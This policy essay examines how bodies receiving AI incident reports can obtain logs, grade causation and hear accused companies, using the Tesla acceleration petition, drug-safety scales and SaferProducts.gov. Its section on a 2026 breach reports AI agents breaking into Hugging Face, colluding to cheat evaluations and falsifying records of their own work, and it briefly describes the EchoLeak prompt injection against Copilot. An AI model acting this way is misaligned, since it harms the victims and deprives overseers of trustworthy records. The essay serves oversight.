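The petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas shows what regulators can learn when they get a company's logs. In December 2019, Brian Sparks asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 produced up to then. He alleged that a defect made them accelerate when the driver did not intend it. Sparks had told CNBC that he was shorting Tesla's stock, according to Talking Biz News. Transport Topics' *Tesla Criticizes Acceleration Petition Filed to NHTSA* reported that Tesla called the petition "completely false".

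Sparks relied largely on the number of complaints. He identified 232 in NHTSA's own database, including 203 that reported crashes. The agency added 14 more complaints about crashes, for a total of 246, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), its closing summary. It reviewed 217 crashes in all but did not obtain data for every one. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) gives the breakdown:

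| Crash data | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 118 | 54 per cent |
| Not available | 80 | 37 per cent |
| Not obtained | 19 | 9 per cent |

The data came from Tesla's vehicle logs, event data recorders (devices that store the seconds before a crash) and some video. None of it showed a vehicle fault causing unintended acceleration. In 97 per cent of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data, the logs showed the accelerator at 85 per cent or more. The drivers had not braked in 90 per cent of the crashes, and had braked less than a second before impact in the rest. NHTSA concluded that they had pressed the wrong pedal and denied the petition in January 2021.

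A driver's memory of a crash can differ greatly from the records. One driver, who may have been entirely sincere, said that her Model 3 had stopped in her driveway and that she was waiting for the garage door to open fully when the car shot forward. The log and the video both showed that the car had never stopped, and the video showed that the garage doors were closed. According to the log, the accelerator reading rose from zero to 88 per cent in about one second, and she braked just before the car hit the wall.

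In another complaint, the event was real but the explanation was wrong. An owner saw his parked, empty Model S move down his driveway three times. Sparks presented this as a case in which the driver could not have pressed the wrong pedal. The log showed that the car was off and its motors were applying no force. NHTSA concluded that it had most likely slid on fresh snow.

Machine records also need checking. Recorder reports for several Model 3 crashes reversed the sign of the acceleration data, so a car speeding up appeared to be slowing down. Tesla later corrected its reporting software. Ronald Belt, a researcher whose analysis Sparks had submitted, had based his theory of a faulty brake-light switch on the reversed figures. The recorder in the driveway crash also failed to record the late braking shown in the log. Comparing the two records with each other and with the video revealed both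 errors.

But the log and the recorder are not independent evidence of what the driver's foot did, because both get the accelerator reading from the car's drive unit. A fault there could put the same false reading in both. In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), Belt claims to have found such a fault. NHTSA had already described the safeguards against false readings, including two separate pedal sensors and a processor that checks them, but in mid-2023 it opened a review of a request to reconsider the denial. That review was still unresolved in March 2026, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect*, which is about a different petition.

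The 99 crashes without data are another gap in the evidence. If the 118 with data were a random sample and none involved a vehicle fault, the method used for re-running prompts would put the share of crashes with a fault at no more than about 2.5 per cent, or two or three of the other 99. But the sample was not random, because most of the crashes without data either were reported after the investigation opened or had no data to collect. The closing summary is therefore right to limit its finding to cases "in which event data was available".

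NHTSA also set aside six crashes that it considered unrelated to the petition. In one, a car using Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stopped behind another vehicle at a red light and then moved unexpectedly. That complaint might have been more relevant to an AI incident database than any of the others.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the Tesla case, the named company supplied much of the evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim had its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The company could tell from these records that an autonomous AI system had carried out the breach, but not which model the system used.

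Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI found out that the agents were its own. On 19 July it was investigating what looked like a separate problem inside its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials it had found during that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident. Both had identified the same credentials before they shared their findings, which corroborates the event much more strongly than two press statements that agree.

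Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so it used an openly available model on its own computers. Without that analysis, the link might have taken longer to find or never have emerged. The Record noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would otherwise have identified the attack. A receiving body that wants to examine such logs with AI would be wise to have a suitable model ready.

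OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July and brought in outsiders to check its account. According to OpenAI (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate what had happened in both companies' networks and how it had affected third parties. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

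The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two they had planned. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had put the datasets together and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete set. Although OpenAI cooperated, it chose the records, and the outside reviewers needed time to notice the gaps.

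Redwood Research reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified passages recording their own work, all on a small scale. Anyone who checks an agent's actions therefore needs a log that the agent cannot write to, or a record from the system it acted on.

OpenAI also limited the review to seven agreed questions and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), the reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

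| Record | Holder | Outsiders who examined it | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of more than 17,000 intruder actions | Hugging Face | Forensic specialists working for Hugging Face | Whose agents they were, until OpenAI compared its findings |
| Records of activity in OpenAI's network | OpenAI | CrowdStrike, working for OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's account was complete, since the public could not search the records |
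| Transcripts, messages and files | OpenAI | Three reviewers from METR and Redwood | Events before 7 July and after 13 July |
| The model mainly responsible | OpenAI | Nobody | How it would behave in a new test |

The last row matters because the reviewers could not re-run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. To get through the transcripts, the reviewers relied heavily on other OpenAI models, including one that had played a small part in the incident.

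OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised their public reports of the incident during July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face softened one of its claims and that OpenAI disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are a good sign because they preserve what each company knew at the time. Such corrections are also a reason for a database to keep the earlier versions of a report.

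There is very strong evidence that the breach happened and that OpenAI's agents carried it out. But much of the detail about what went on inside OpenAI depends on records that OpenAI selected. The Decoder reported that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

### When the named company holds the log

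Unlike Hugging Face, most people who report harm don't have a full record of what happened, because only the company they blame has one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. They note that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting.

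The log may disappear before anyone asks for it. In 2025, OpenAI's stated policy was to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. Under such a policy, if the heart patient deleted his chat on 10 March, it could be gone by 9 April, and a regulator that began checking in May would be too late to obtain it.

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. The Act also does not specify that logs must cover tool calls or changes to the agent's memory. The high-risk duties have been postponed and do not apply yet, and an ordinary chatbot may not count as high-risk.

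Privacy law limits what a company can hand over. Conversations can contain medical details, confessions and information about people who never used the chatbot. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act may also prevent a company from giving them to a government agency without a warrant or the user's consent, although it is unsettled how far the act covers chatbots. The heart patient can solve much of this problem by consenting to a request limited to one account and one evening, but an anonymous reporter can't do so without giving up some anonymity.

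The patient can ask the company for the record himself. In the EU, people have a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. California gives larger businesses 45 days to answer a similar request. A regulator with no power over the company could get the record this way, but the patient would receive the file first and could alter it. He should ask the company to send the regulator a copy, or at least a hash of the file, at the same time.

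Legal powers to demand records vary widely. NHTSA can require carmakers to supply information and seek fines if they refuse. Its 2023 letter to Tesla about a later petition requested information and set out the allegation the agency was examining (NHTSA, 2023). The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities will be able to request the logs of high-risk systems once the duties for those systems apply. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no express power to demand a company's logs. The AIID and other independent databases can only ask for records.

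Courts can go further by ordering a company to keep and hand over chatbot records. In May 2025, a US judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September. In November, the court overrode OpenAI's privacy objections and ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Few people with a complaint about one bad answer could afford such a lawsuit.

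A receiving body without these powers can still send the company a dated request to preserve the relevant records on the day a serious report arrives. The request should name the account, if the reporter agrees, and cover several hours on either side of the reported time. If the company later says the records have expired, staff can check whether this happened before or after the request. If it happened before, the missing records neither support nor undermine the report. If the company deleted them afterwards without a good explanation, staff have reason to give its denial less weight.

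## Checking that the AI system caused the harm

Complete logs can still leave the cause of a harm open. In a second hypothetical case, a woman talks to a companion chatbot for about three hours a night from January to May. In May she enters hospital with psychosis, convinced that her neighbours are spying on her. The logs show that the chatbot agreed with this belief on eleven nights, and the hospital confirms her stay. Nobody disputes either fact, but her family reports that the chatbot made her ill, and there are other possible explanations:

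- She had a similar episode at 22, years before she used a chatbot.
- She had been sleeping badly, smoking cannabis and reading an online forum about surveillance.
- She had instructed the chatbot always to take her side.
- She also used a second chatbot, which may have given her the idea.
- The company that ran the app may have set it to agree with users so that they kept talking.

The illness may also have come first and led her to spend her nights with a chatbot. People in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly and withdraw from their friends.

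Several of these explanations could be true at once. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and EU definitions cover harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads. A chatbot that worsened an existing illness might therefore qualify. The AIID's inclusion test depends only on whether much the same harm would probably have happened anyway. A receiving body that wants a more precise answer has to grade the evidence, as drug-safety staff have done for decades.

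### How medicine grades a single report

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* defines the six categories of one widely used method. The centre, in Sweden, works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug monitoring.

| Category | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug that explains the event; plausible improvement after stopping; a specific, recognised medical event; if necessary, its return after another dose |
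| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable; plausible other explanations |
| Conditional | A need for more data, which staff may already be examining |
| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supplement |

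Assessors usually start with "possible" or "probable" and try the next category up or down. The centre expects very few reports to reach "certain", and says that giving a patient the suspect drug again is rarely ethical. It also warns that grading cannot prove a connection between the drug and the event.

The Naranjo scale uses points instead of an overall judgement. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) sets out its ten questions, which are slightly shortened here. An answer of "Do not know" always scores 0.

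| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped, or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
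| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". A new kind of reaction will rarely score 9, because it can score at most 6 without earlier reports, previous exposure, a repeat dose, a placebo, a blood test or a change of dose.

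### How often assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases, first with conventional categories and six weeks later with the scale. Pairs of assessors agreed on 41 to 57 per cent of cases the first time and 83 to 92 per cent the second. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was at most 0.37 without the scale and at least 0.69 with it. The question about other causes produced the most disagreement, so assessors may also disagree about the woman's case, which depends heavily on that question.

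Assessors can agree and still be wrong. Since there was no set of cases with known causes, Naranjo and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing the assessors' answers with the opinions of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper.

Later tests were less encouraging. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury, cites a 2008 Spanish study of 225 suspected cases. Two reviewers agreed on only 45 per cent of cases when they used the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.17), but on 72 per cent when they used a scale designed for liver injury. A body that receives many reports of psychosis after chatbot use might likewise do better with questions written for that harm.

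The choice of questionnaire can also change the causality rating. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), seven investigators assessed 40 cases with the Naranjo scale, and 3 per cent of their ratings were "definite". With a new tool developed in Liverpool, 45 per cent of ratings for the same cases were "definite". Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, used the Liverpool tool on 48 cases from South African hospitals, and only 3 of 96 ratings were "definite".

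Assessors agreed in 34 of the 48 cases with the WHO-UMC system and in 22 with the Liverpool tool, although Mouton and colleagues had expected a flowchart to produce more agreement than the looser WHO-UMC categories. That result may not hold elsewhere, because *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, a Brazilian preprint, reports only slight agreement among three professionals who used the WHO-UMC system. The South African assessors also seemed to have personal habits, with one favouring "probable", another "possible" and another "unlikely" whichever method they used.

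One person's grade is weak evidence, so two people should grade each serious report separately. The receiving body should keep both graders' answers to each question so that later readers can see where the graders disagreed.

### Adapting the criteria to a chatbot

The following adaptation is the author's illustration, and nobody has tested it.

To judge timing, staff must first decide what counts as the woman's exposure. She opened the app in January, but on 2 April the chatbot agreed for the first time that her neighbours were spying on her. If she had already told her sister in March that they were spying, the chatbot's answer may have strengthened the belief but cannot have started it. Staff could compare what she wrote and did before and after 2 April.

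To check for recurrence, doctors ask whether a reaction fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. The woman stopped using the chatbot in hospital and recovered, but she also slept properly and took antipsychotic medicine. The Naranjo instructions in LiverTox give no point for improvement that comes from treating an underlying disease. The case would be stronger if she later chose to use the chatbot again and fell ill again, but staff could not ask her to try it.

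Checking for other causes means looking at her medical history, drug use and sleep. Several nights without sleep might have set off the episode on their own. A family history of psychosis is a susceptibility, which does not count as an alternative cause under the instructions. A chatbot, like a drug, can harm vulnerable people in particular, so the company could not dismiss the report merely by showing that she was vulnerable.

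A known pattern would be a set of well-documented cases in which the same model release encouraged other users' delusions. But news coverage of one case can prompt similar reports, and the first person harmed by a new fault will have no earlier cases to cite. The WHO-UMC system gives previous knowledge less weight because its main purpose is to detect unknown reactions.

The hospital's records are objective evidence of the psychosis, and the logs are objective evidence of the chatbot's answers, but neither connects the two. Such a connection can be easier to find for a chatbot's text than for a tablet, because a person may act on something specific in the text. If the chatbot suggested one night that the neighbours had hidden a microphone in her smoke alarm, and she tore the alarm off the ceiling the next morning, that detail would link the answer to what she did.

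On the Naranjo scale, she would score +2 for falling ill after she began using the app, −1 because lack of sleep could explain the episode, and +1 for the hospital's confirmation. The total of 2 means "possible". The same evidence could support a different grade if staff defined exposure differently. If they counted it from 2 April and found that the delusion had begun in March, the +2 would become −1 and the result would be "doubtful". If they kept the January date and ruled out every other cause, she would score 5, which is "probable".

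The heart patient doubled his dose soon after reading the advice, which makes his case look easier. Staff still have to establish both that the advice led to the overdose and that the overdose put him in hospital, and a medical scale fits only the second question. If they are 60 per cent sure that he would have kept to his dose without the advice, and 90 per cent sure that the overdose put him in hospital, they can be only 54 per cent sure of both, assuming the two judgements are independent.

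### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The woman may have used several releases of a model under one product name, whereas a tablet of a given drug and strength should be the same in January and in May. Regulated AI products change too. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had undergone software updates. An earlier report about the same product may therefore concern a system that behaved differently. Even the developer may struggle to identify which change altered the system's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness was not obvious to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

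Timing is also weak evidence when exposure is continuous. Because the woman used the chatbot every night, any illness that began during those months would have begun within a day of a conversation, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Staff would have to look for changes in her exposure, such as a week when she travelled without her phone or a night when the chatbot's tone changed.

Staff can safely replay her messages to the same model, but this tests only what the model writes. They cannot expose her, or anyone else at risk, to the conversation again to see who falls ill. Her increasingly suspicious messages also helped produce the chatbot's answers, so a replay cannot separate her illness from the exposure. This differs from a drug report, where the patient's symptoms do not change what is in the tablet.

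### Dividing the cause among several parties

Suppose one company developed the model, another built the companion app and wrote its system prompt, and a student counselling service operated the app and switched off a safety filter. The woman using the app also instructed it to take her side. None of them would know what to fix from a finding that "the AI" caused the harm.

Staff with access to all the parts could replay her messages 100 times under each of several conditions. The results below are invented.

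| Condition | Answers that agreed with the delusion |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | 60 |
| Without the app builder's system prompt | 10 |
| With a different developer's model | 15 |
| With the operator's safety filter switched on | 20 |
| Without the user's instruction | 55 |

The model, the system prompt and the missing filter all mattered a great deal, while her instruction mattered little. These results can't be converted directly into percentages of blame, because the four changes would prevent 50, 45, 40 and 5 bad answers, a total of 140, but there were only 60 to prevent. The counts overlap because many of those answers needed several conditions at once, so removing any one condition would have prevented the answer. A database should list each party that contributed and what it did, without requiring their shares to add up to 100 per cent.

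Most investigators cannot run such a test, because companies hold the parts it requires. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI agent incidents into three types. System factors include training data and system prompts. Contextual factors include an ambiguous task or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs from every component, not just the model, along with a record of changes between versions and, for severe incidents, access to the system. For each tool, they need its version, any errors, and its state before, during and after the incident.

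Without these records, the cause of a failure can remain uncertain. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those faults might need different repairs. Copilot's written reasoning would help, but such reasoning does not always match the process that produced a model's answer.

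When several agents interact, there may be no single faulty system. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. An investigator who tested each algorithm alone might find nothing wrong. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes each incident. A reporting form with room for only one system has the same weakness.

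Outsiders sometimes do not know whose agent acted, as Hugging Face found after its breach. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution, along with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET notes that transport already has investigative boards that identify root causes. An identifier that tied each agent to its developer and operator might have shortened the search in July, but investigators would still have had to find out why the agents attacked.

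### AI medical devices in MAUDE

The FDA collects reports about AI medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

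Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in their table the four largest product categories account for only 776, or 82 per cent. The concentration of reports does not show that these products were worse, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. Nobody can compare the rates of harm without knowing how much each product was used.

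Every report lacked the location of the event, and 298 lacked its date. Another field was missing in 610 reports, which did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. (The paper gives this as 73 per cent, but 610 of 943 is 65 per cent.) Dates and reporters' occupations were missing more often than in reports about other devices. These gaps made it hard to investigate specific causes, judge a reporter's expertise or decide who was responsible. Manufacturers could not always fill them. DarioHealth, for example, recorded that one user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

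The event categories did not establish cause either. Two of the 943 events were classified as deaths in MAUDE. Both people had used the glucose monitor, but one report stated that the death was unrelated to it, and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a clean result, and the manufacturer filed the event as an injury. The manufacturer later investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues distinguish between deaths that occur while using a device, deaths due to the device, and deaths due to its AI component, but MAUDE's event type does not show which of these a report describes.

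Even finding the relevant reports takes a lot of work because device nomenclature has no AI-specific codes, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Newer work suggests that incomplete reports may still be useful. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which 52 appeared in MAUDE and 43 were recalled. They combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. Nine of the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information" were recalled, compared with 34 of the other 885. The numbers are small, and the estimated effect is compatible with no increase in the risk of recall. Some reports may also have arrived after the recall. But the result gives a regulator a reason not to discard a report just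 because nobody could establish the cause.

### Should a database demand proof of cause?

Companies have a legitimate complaint about databases that accept unproven claims. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. Eight malfunctions were reported before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, which relays a Reuters investigation. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second also includes adverse events and the number of operations in each period is not given. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during surgery that went wrong, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). If the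 AI was not at fault, the company may have lost sales because of reports that were not presented as proof.

Proof would also make the entries more useful to engineers and researchers, who could count confirmed faults without first removing coincidences. Babic and colleagues would like an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone reports them, so readers could be more confident that the device or its AI was involved.

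Very few reports could pass a test that required proof of cause. In the South African test, assessors chose "definite" in only 8 of 96 WHO-UMC assessments, and those cases came with hospital records. The first reports of a new harm are the hardest to prove, but they are also among the most valuable. Wei and Heim list identifying new risks among the main uses of incident reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report. A database that rejected each report for lack of proof would never hold enough of them to reveal the pattern. The US vaccine reporting system accepts reports without proof of cause for much the same reason.

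Suppose ten doctors each report a case like the woman's, and each case has a 30 per cent chance of being due to the chatbot. No single report comes close to proof, but if the cases are independent, the chance that the chatbot caused none of them is only 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If the cases had a shared explanation, such as a new street drug in one city, the true chance would be much higher. Staff could look for such an explanation only if they had kept the reports.

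Requiring proof of causation would also let the named company keep a report out of the database by withholding its logs, old model version or settings.

The case for requiring proof is much stronger for the database's conclusions about cause than for the reports it accepts. A receiving body can accept a report once a causal link is at least possible, record the competing explanations, and require much stronger evidence before it counts the AI system as the cause. Staff would enter the woman's report as "possible" and record her sleep loss and the April date. If three more hospitals each described a patient whose delusions the same model release had encouraged, staff could regrade all four cases.

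## Hearing the named company and deciding what to publish

A company that a report blames may know at once that part of the report is wrong, for example because it didn't make the product or because its log shows a different answer from the one reported. It also has an interest in keeping the report from the public. US product-safety law has dealt with this conflict since March 2011, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened SaferProducts.gov, a public database of harm from products such as toys, cots and heaters. The procedure comes from section 2055a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* and from the Commission's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021).

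### From report to public record at SaferProducts.gov

Almost anyone may report. The rule lists consumers, government agencies, health professionals, childcare providers and public safety bodies. "Consumers" includes relatives, lawyers, investigators and people who saw somebody using the product. Campaign groups and trade associations qualify if they have a public safety purpose. A rival of the named company could probably report through a lawyer or a trade association, and a report need not include a declaration of interest.

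The Commission publishes a report only if it contains:

- a description of the product;
- the name of the manufacturer, or of the company that sells it under its own brand;
- a description of an injury, illness or death, or of a risk of one;
- the date, at least approximately;
- the reporter's category;
- the reporter's name and postal address, which stay private;
- a statement that the report is true to the best of the reporter's knowledge;
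- consent to publication.

In the rule, "verification" means the statement of truth, although nobody has checked anything at that point. The statement may discourage lying, but it doesn't guard against honest mistakes.

Two of the other requirements would cause problems for AI reports. An employee who insists on anonymity could never get a report published. And if the Commission can't identify the product's maker, it keeps the report for internal use. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a pharmacy's chatbot often doesn't know whose model is behind it, so an AI regulator would have to let staff fill in the name.

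Once a report is complete, the Commission has to move quickly.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Send the report to the company | 5 business days after receipt, where practicable |
| Publish it | By the 10th business day after sending it |
| Publish it if the model and serial number are missing | On the 15th business day after sending it |
| Extra delay if someone gives notice of a serious inaccuracy before publication | Up to 5 days |
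| Correct or remove an error in a published report | 7 business days after deciding that it is an error |

Congress added the extra five days in 2011. The Commission's rule is older and still describes publication on the tenth day regardless, but the statute overrides it.

An exemption makes this pace possible. Before the CPSC discloses information that identifies a manufacturer, it normally has to give the company 15 days' notice and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate. Congress lifted those duties for reports of harm from the public but kept them for reports that companies send about their own products.

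The company receives the report without the reporter's name, unless the reporter agrees in writing to share it. The Commission withholds photographs that could identify someone, and medical records that the patient has not agreed to release. A company that gets the reporter's contact details may use them only to check the report, not for sales, marketing or warranty business. The company can send a comment, with its own statement of truth, and ask the Commission to publish it beside the report.

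### Claims of material inaccuracy

The company can also try to stop or change the report by claiming that it is "materially inaccurate". Under the rule, this means that it contains false or misleading information important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. Naming the wrong manufacturer would normally qualify, but misspelling a street name would not.

Whoever claims that a report contains an error must prove it by identifying the exact words in dispute and supplying evidence. The claimant must also state whether the Commission could fix the error without removing the whole report. The Commission recommends that anyone who wants a quick decision keep the claim to five pages. If it upholds the claim, it can leave out the false part, correct it or add a correction, and under the rule it should prefer correction to exclusion where possible. On its website, the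 CPSC warns people who submit reports that a company's claim will not necessarily lead to their report's removal.

The procedure also applies to the company's comments. Anyone, including the reporter, can challenge a comment that misstates a fact, such as whether the Commission is still investigating.

The Commission has seven business days to act once it decides that a published report is inaccurate, but the statute sets no deadline for that decision. A company with a good case could wait months while the inaccurate report stays online.

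It is also hard to tell how often such claims succeed. The U.S. Code requires the Commission to tell Congress each year how many reports and comments it received, published, and corrected or removed, but not how many claims companies made. Fifty corrections in a year could follow 60 claims or 1,000, and some may not have started with a company. An AI regulator should publish the number of claims made, upheld in full, upheld in part and rejected, and how long each decision took.

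### Company Doe

The first lawsuit over the database concerned a report that a local government agency had sent to the CPSC, which attributed an infant's death to a consumer product. The manufacturer, which sued as "Company Doe", objected that the report was confusing and contradictory. It then made five claims of material inaccuracy, and the report went through four versions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Revised Memorandum Opinion* (2012).

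The Commission accepted the first two claims and cut the report each time. The company sued in October 2011, on the day the Commission produced the third version. Around that time the Commission had also begun its own investigation, apparently without the company's knowledge. After seeing the results, the Commission's expert seems to have accepted the company's account of how the injury came about (the details are blacked out in the published opinion), though he still thought the product was associated with the injury. A senior official rejected the expert's conclusion about how the injury came about without explaining why. The Commission then accepted part of the fourth claim, removed one more word, and rejected the fifth because the company had not met its burden of proof. It had given no reasons for its earlier rulings.

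A court reviewing an agency's decision asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a satisfactory explanation. It does not reinvestigate the death. In July 2012 the judge ruled for the company and barred the Commission from publishing the report in the database.

The public could follow almost none of this. The company had asked to keep the case secret, and the court's local rules kept the papers sealed "temporarily" until the judge decided that request. He did not decide it until he ruled on the whole case nine months later, as the ACLU (2012) pointed out in a brief. His opinion came out three months after that, with nearly all the facts blacked out. Public Citizen, a consumer group that fought the sealing, described a case "with secret facts, secret proceedings and a secret plaintiff" in *Federal appeals court orders records in the "Company Doe" case unsealed*.

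The Commission dropped its own appeal, according to Crowell's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Argument Regarding Sealing of 'Company Doe' Challenge* (2013). Public Citizen and two other consumer groups continued to appeal, but challenged only the secrecy. They won in April 2014, when Judge Floyd held for the appeals court in *Co. v. Citizen* (2014) that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access and that the company should not have been allowed to sue under a false name. He ordered the lower court to unseal the entire case. The company then identified itself as Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*.

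The ban on publication remained in place, so the report stayed out of the database. But the Washington Examiner's *Fourth Circuit sides with court transparency* noted that the appeals court expected unsealing to reveal the report's contents. The company's reputation therefore depended on a court file that few parents would read.

Ergobaby had a real case, and nothing in the outcome shows that its carrier caused the death. Yet the dispute over this report remained largely hidden for about two and a half years after the company sued, although Judge Floyd put the statutory limit for publication at 20 business days from receipt. During that time, parents couldn't read the accusation or the company's answer. A regulator can't stop a company from going to court, but it can give reasons for each ruling, which makes the ruling easier to defend, and it can oppose sealing from the first day. It could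 also publish a placeholder with the type of product and a note that a court is considering whether to allow publication.

### What a company's reply is worth

Company Doe's objections are also good evidence for hearing companies. The Commission accepted at least three of the company's five claims in whole or in part. Without hearing them, it would have published statements that it came to regard as wrong, even though the reporter was a public agency with no obvious motive to mislead. In an AI case the company has even more to contribute, because it usually holds the log.

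But the company may also learn who filed the report. A cot maker that reads about a broken slat can't tell which of 100,000 buyers complained. A chatbot company that receives the heart patient's exact words can search its records for them and probably find his account within minutes, even if the regulator has removed his name. An employee is even easier to identify if she describes a meeting that only three people attended.

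Staff could first send the company a paraphrase, such as "a user reports that on 3 March the app advised doubling a heart medicine", and send the exact words only with the reporter's permission. Engineers could start looking for the fault using the paraphrase, but they might not be able to find the conversation, so the reporter has to choose between more privacy and a better check.

A company can also stall. Company Doe's claims followed new versions of the report or new evidence, but a company that simply wanted time could split one objection into five. It could ask for extensions or not answer at all. The following safeguards would limit the damage:

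- The company has ten business days to reply, and silence does not stop publication. The US consumer-finance complaint system has a similar time limit.
- An objection made before publication can delay it once, by no more than five days. Later objections leave the report online, with a note that staff are considering them.
- A company that disputes a fact has to supply evidence, such as the relevant part of its log. The database prints a bare denial beside the report but does not treat it as proof.
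- The reporter sees the reply and can answer it before staff reach a decision.
- The company may use what it learns only to check the report and fix the fault. Closing the reporter's account or disciplining an employee in response would bring a penalty.
- Staff record their reasons for accepting or rejecting each objection.

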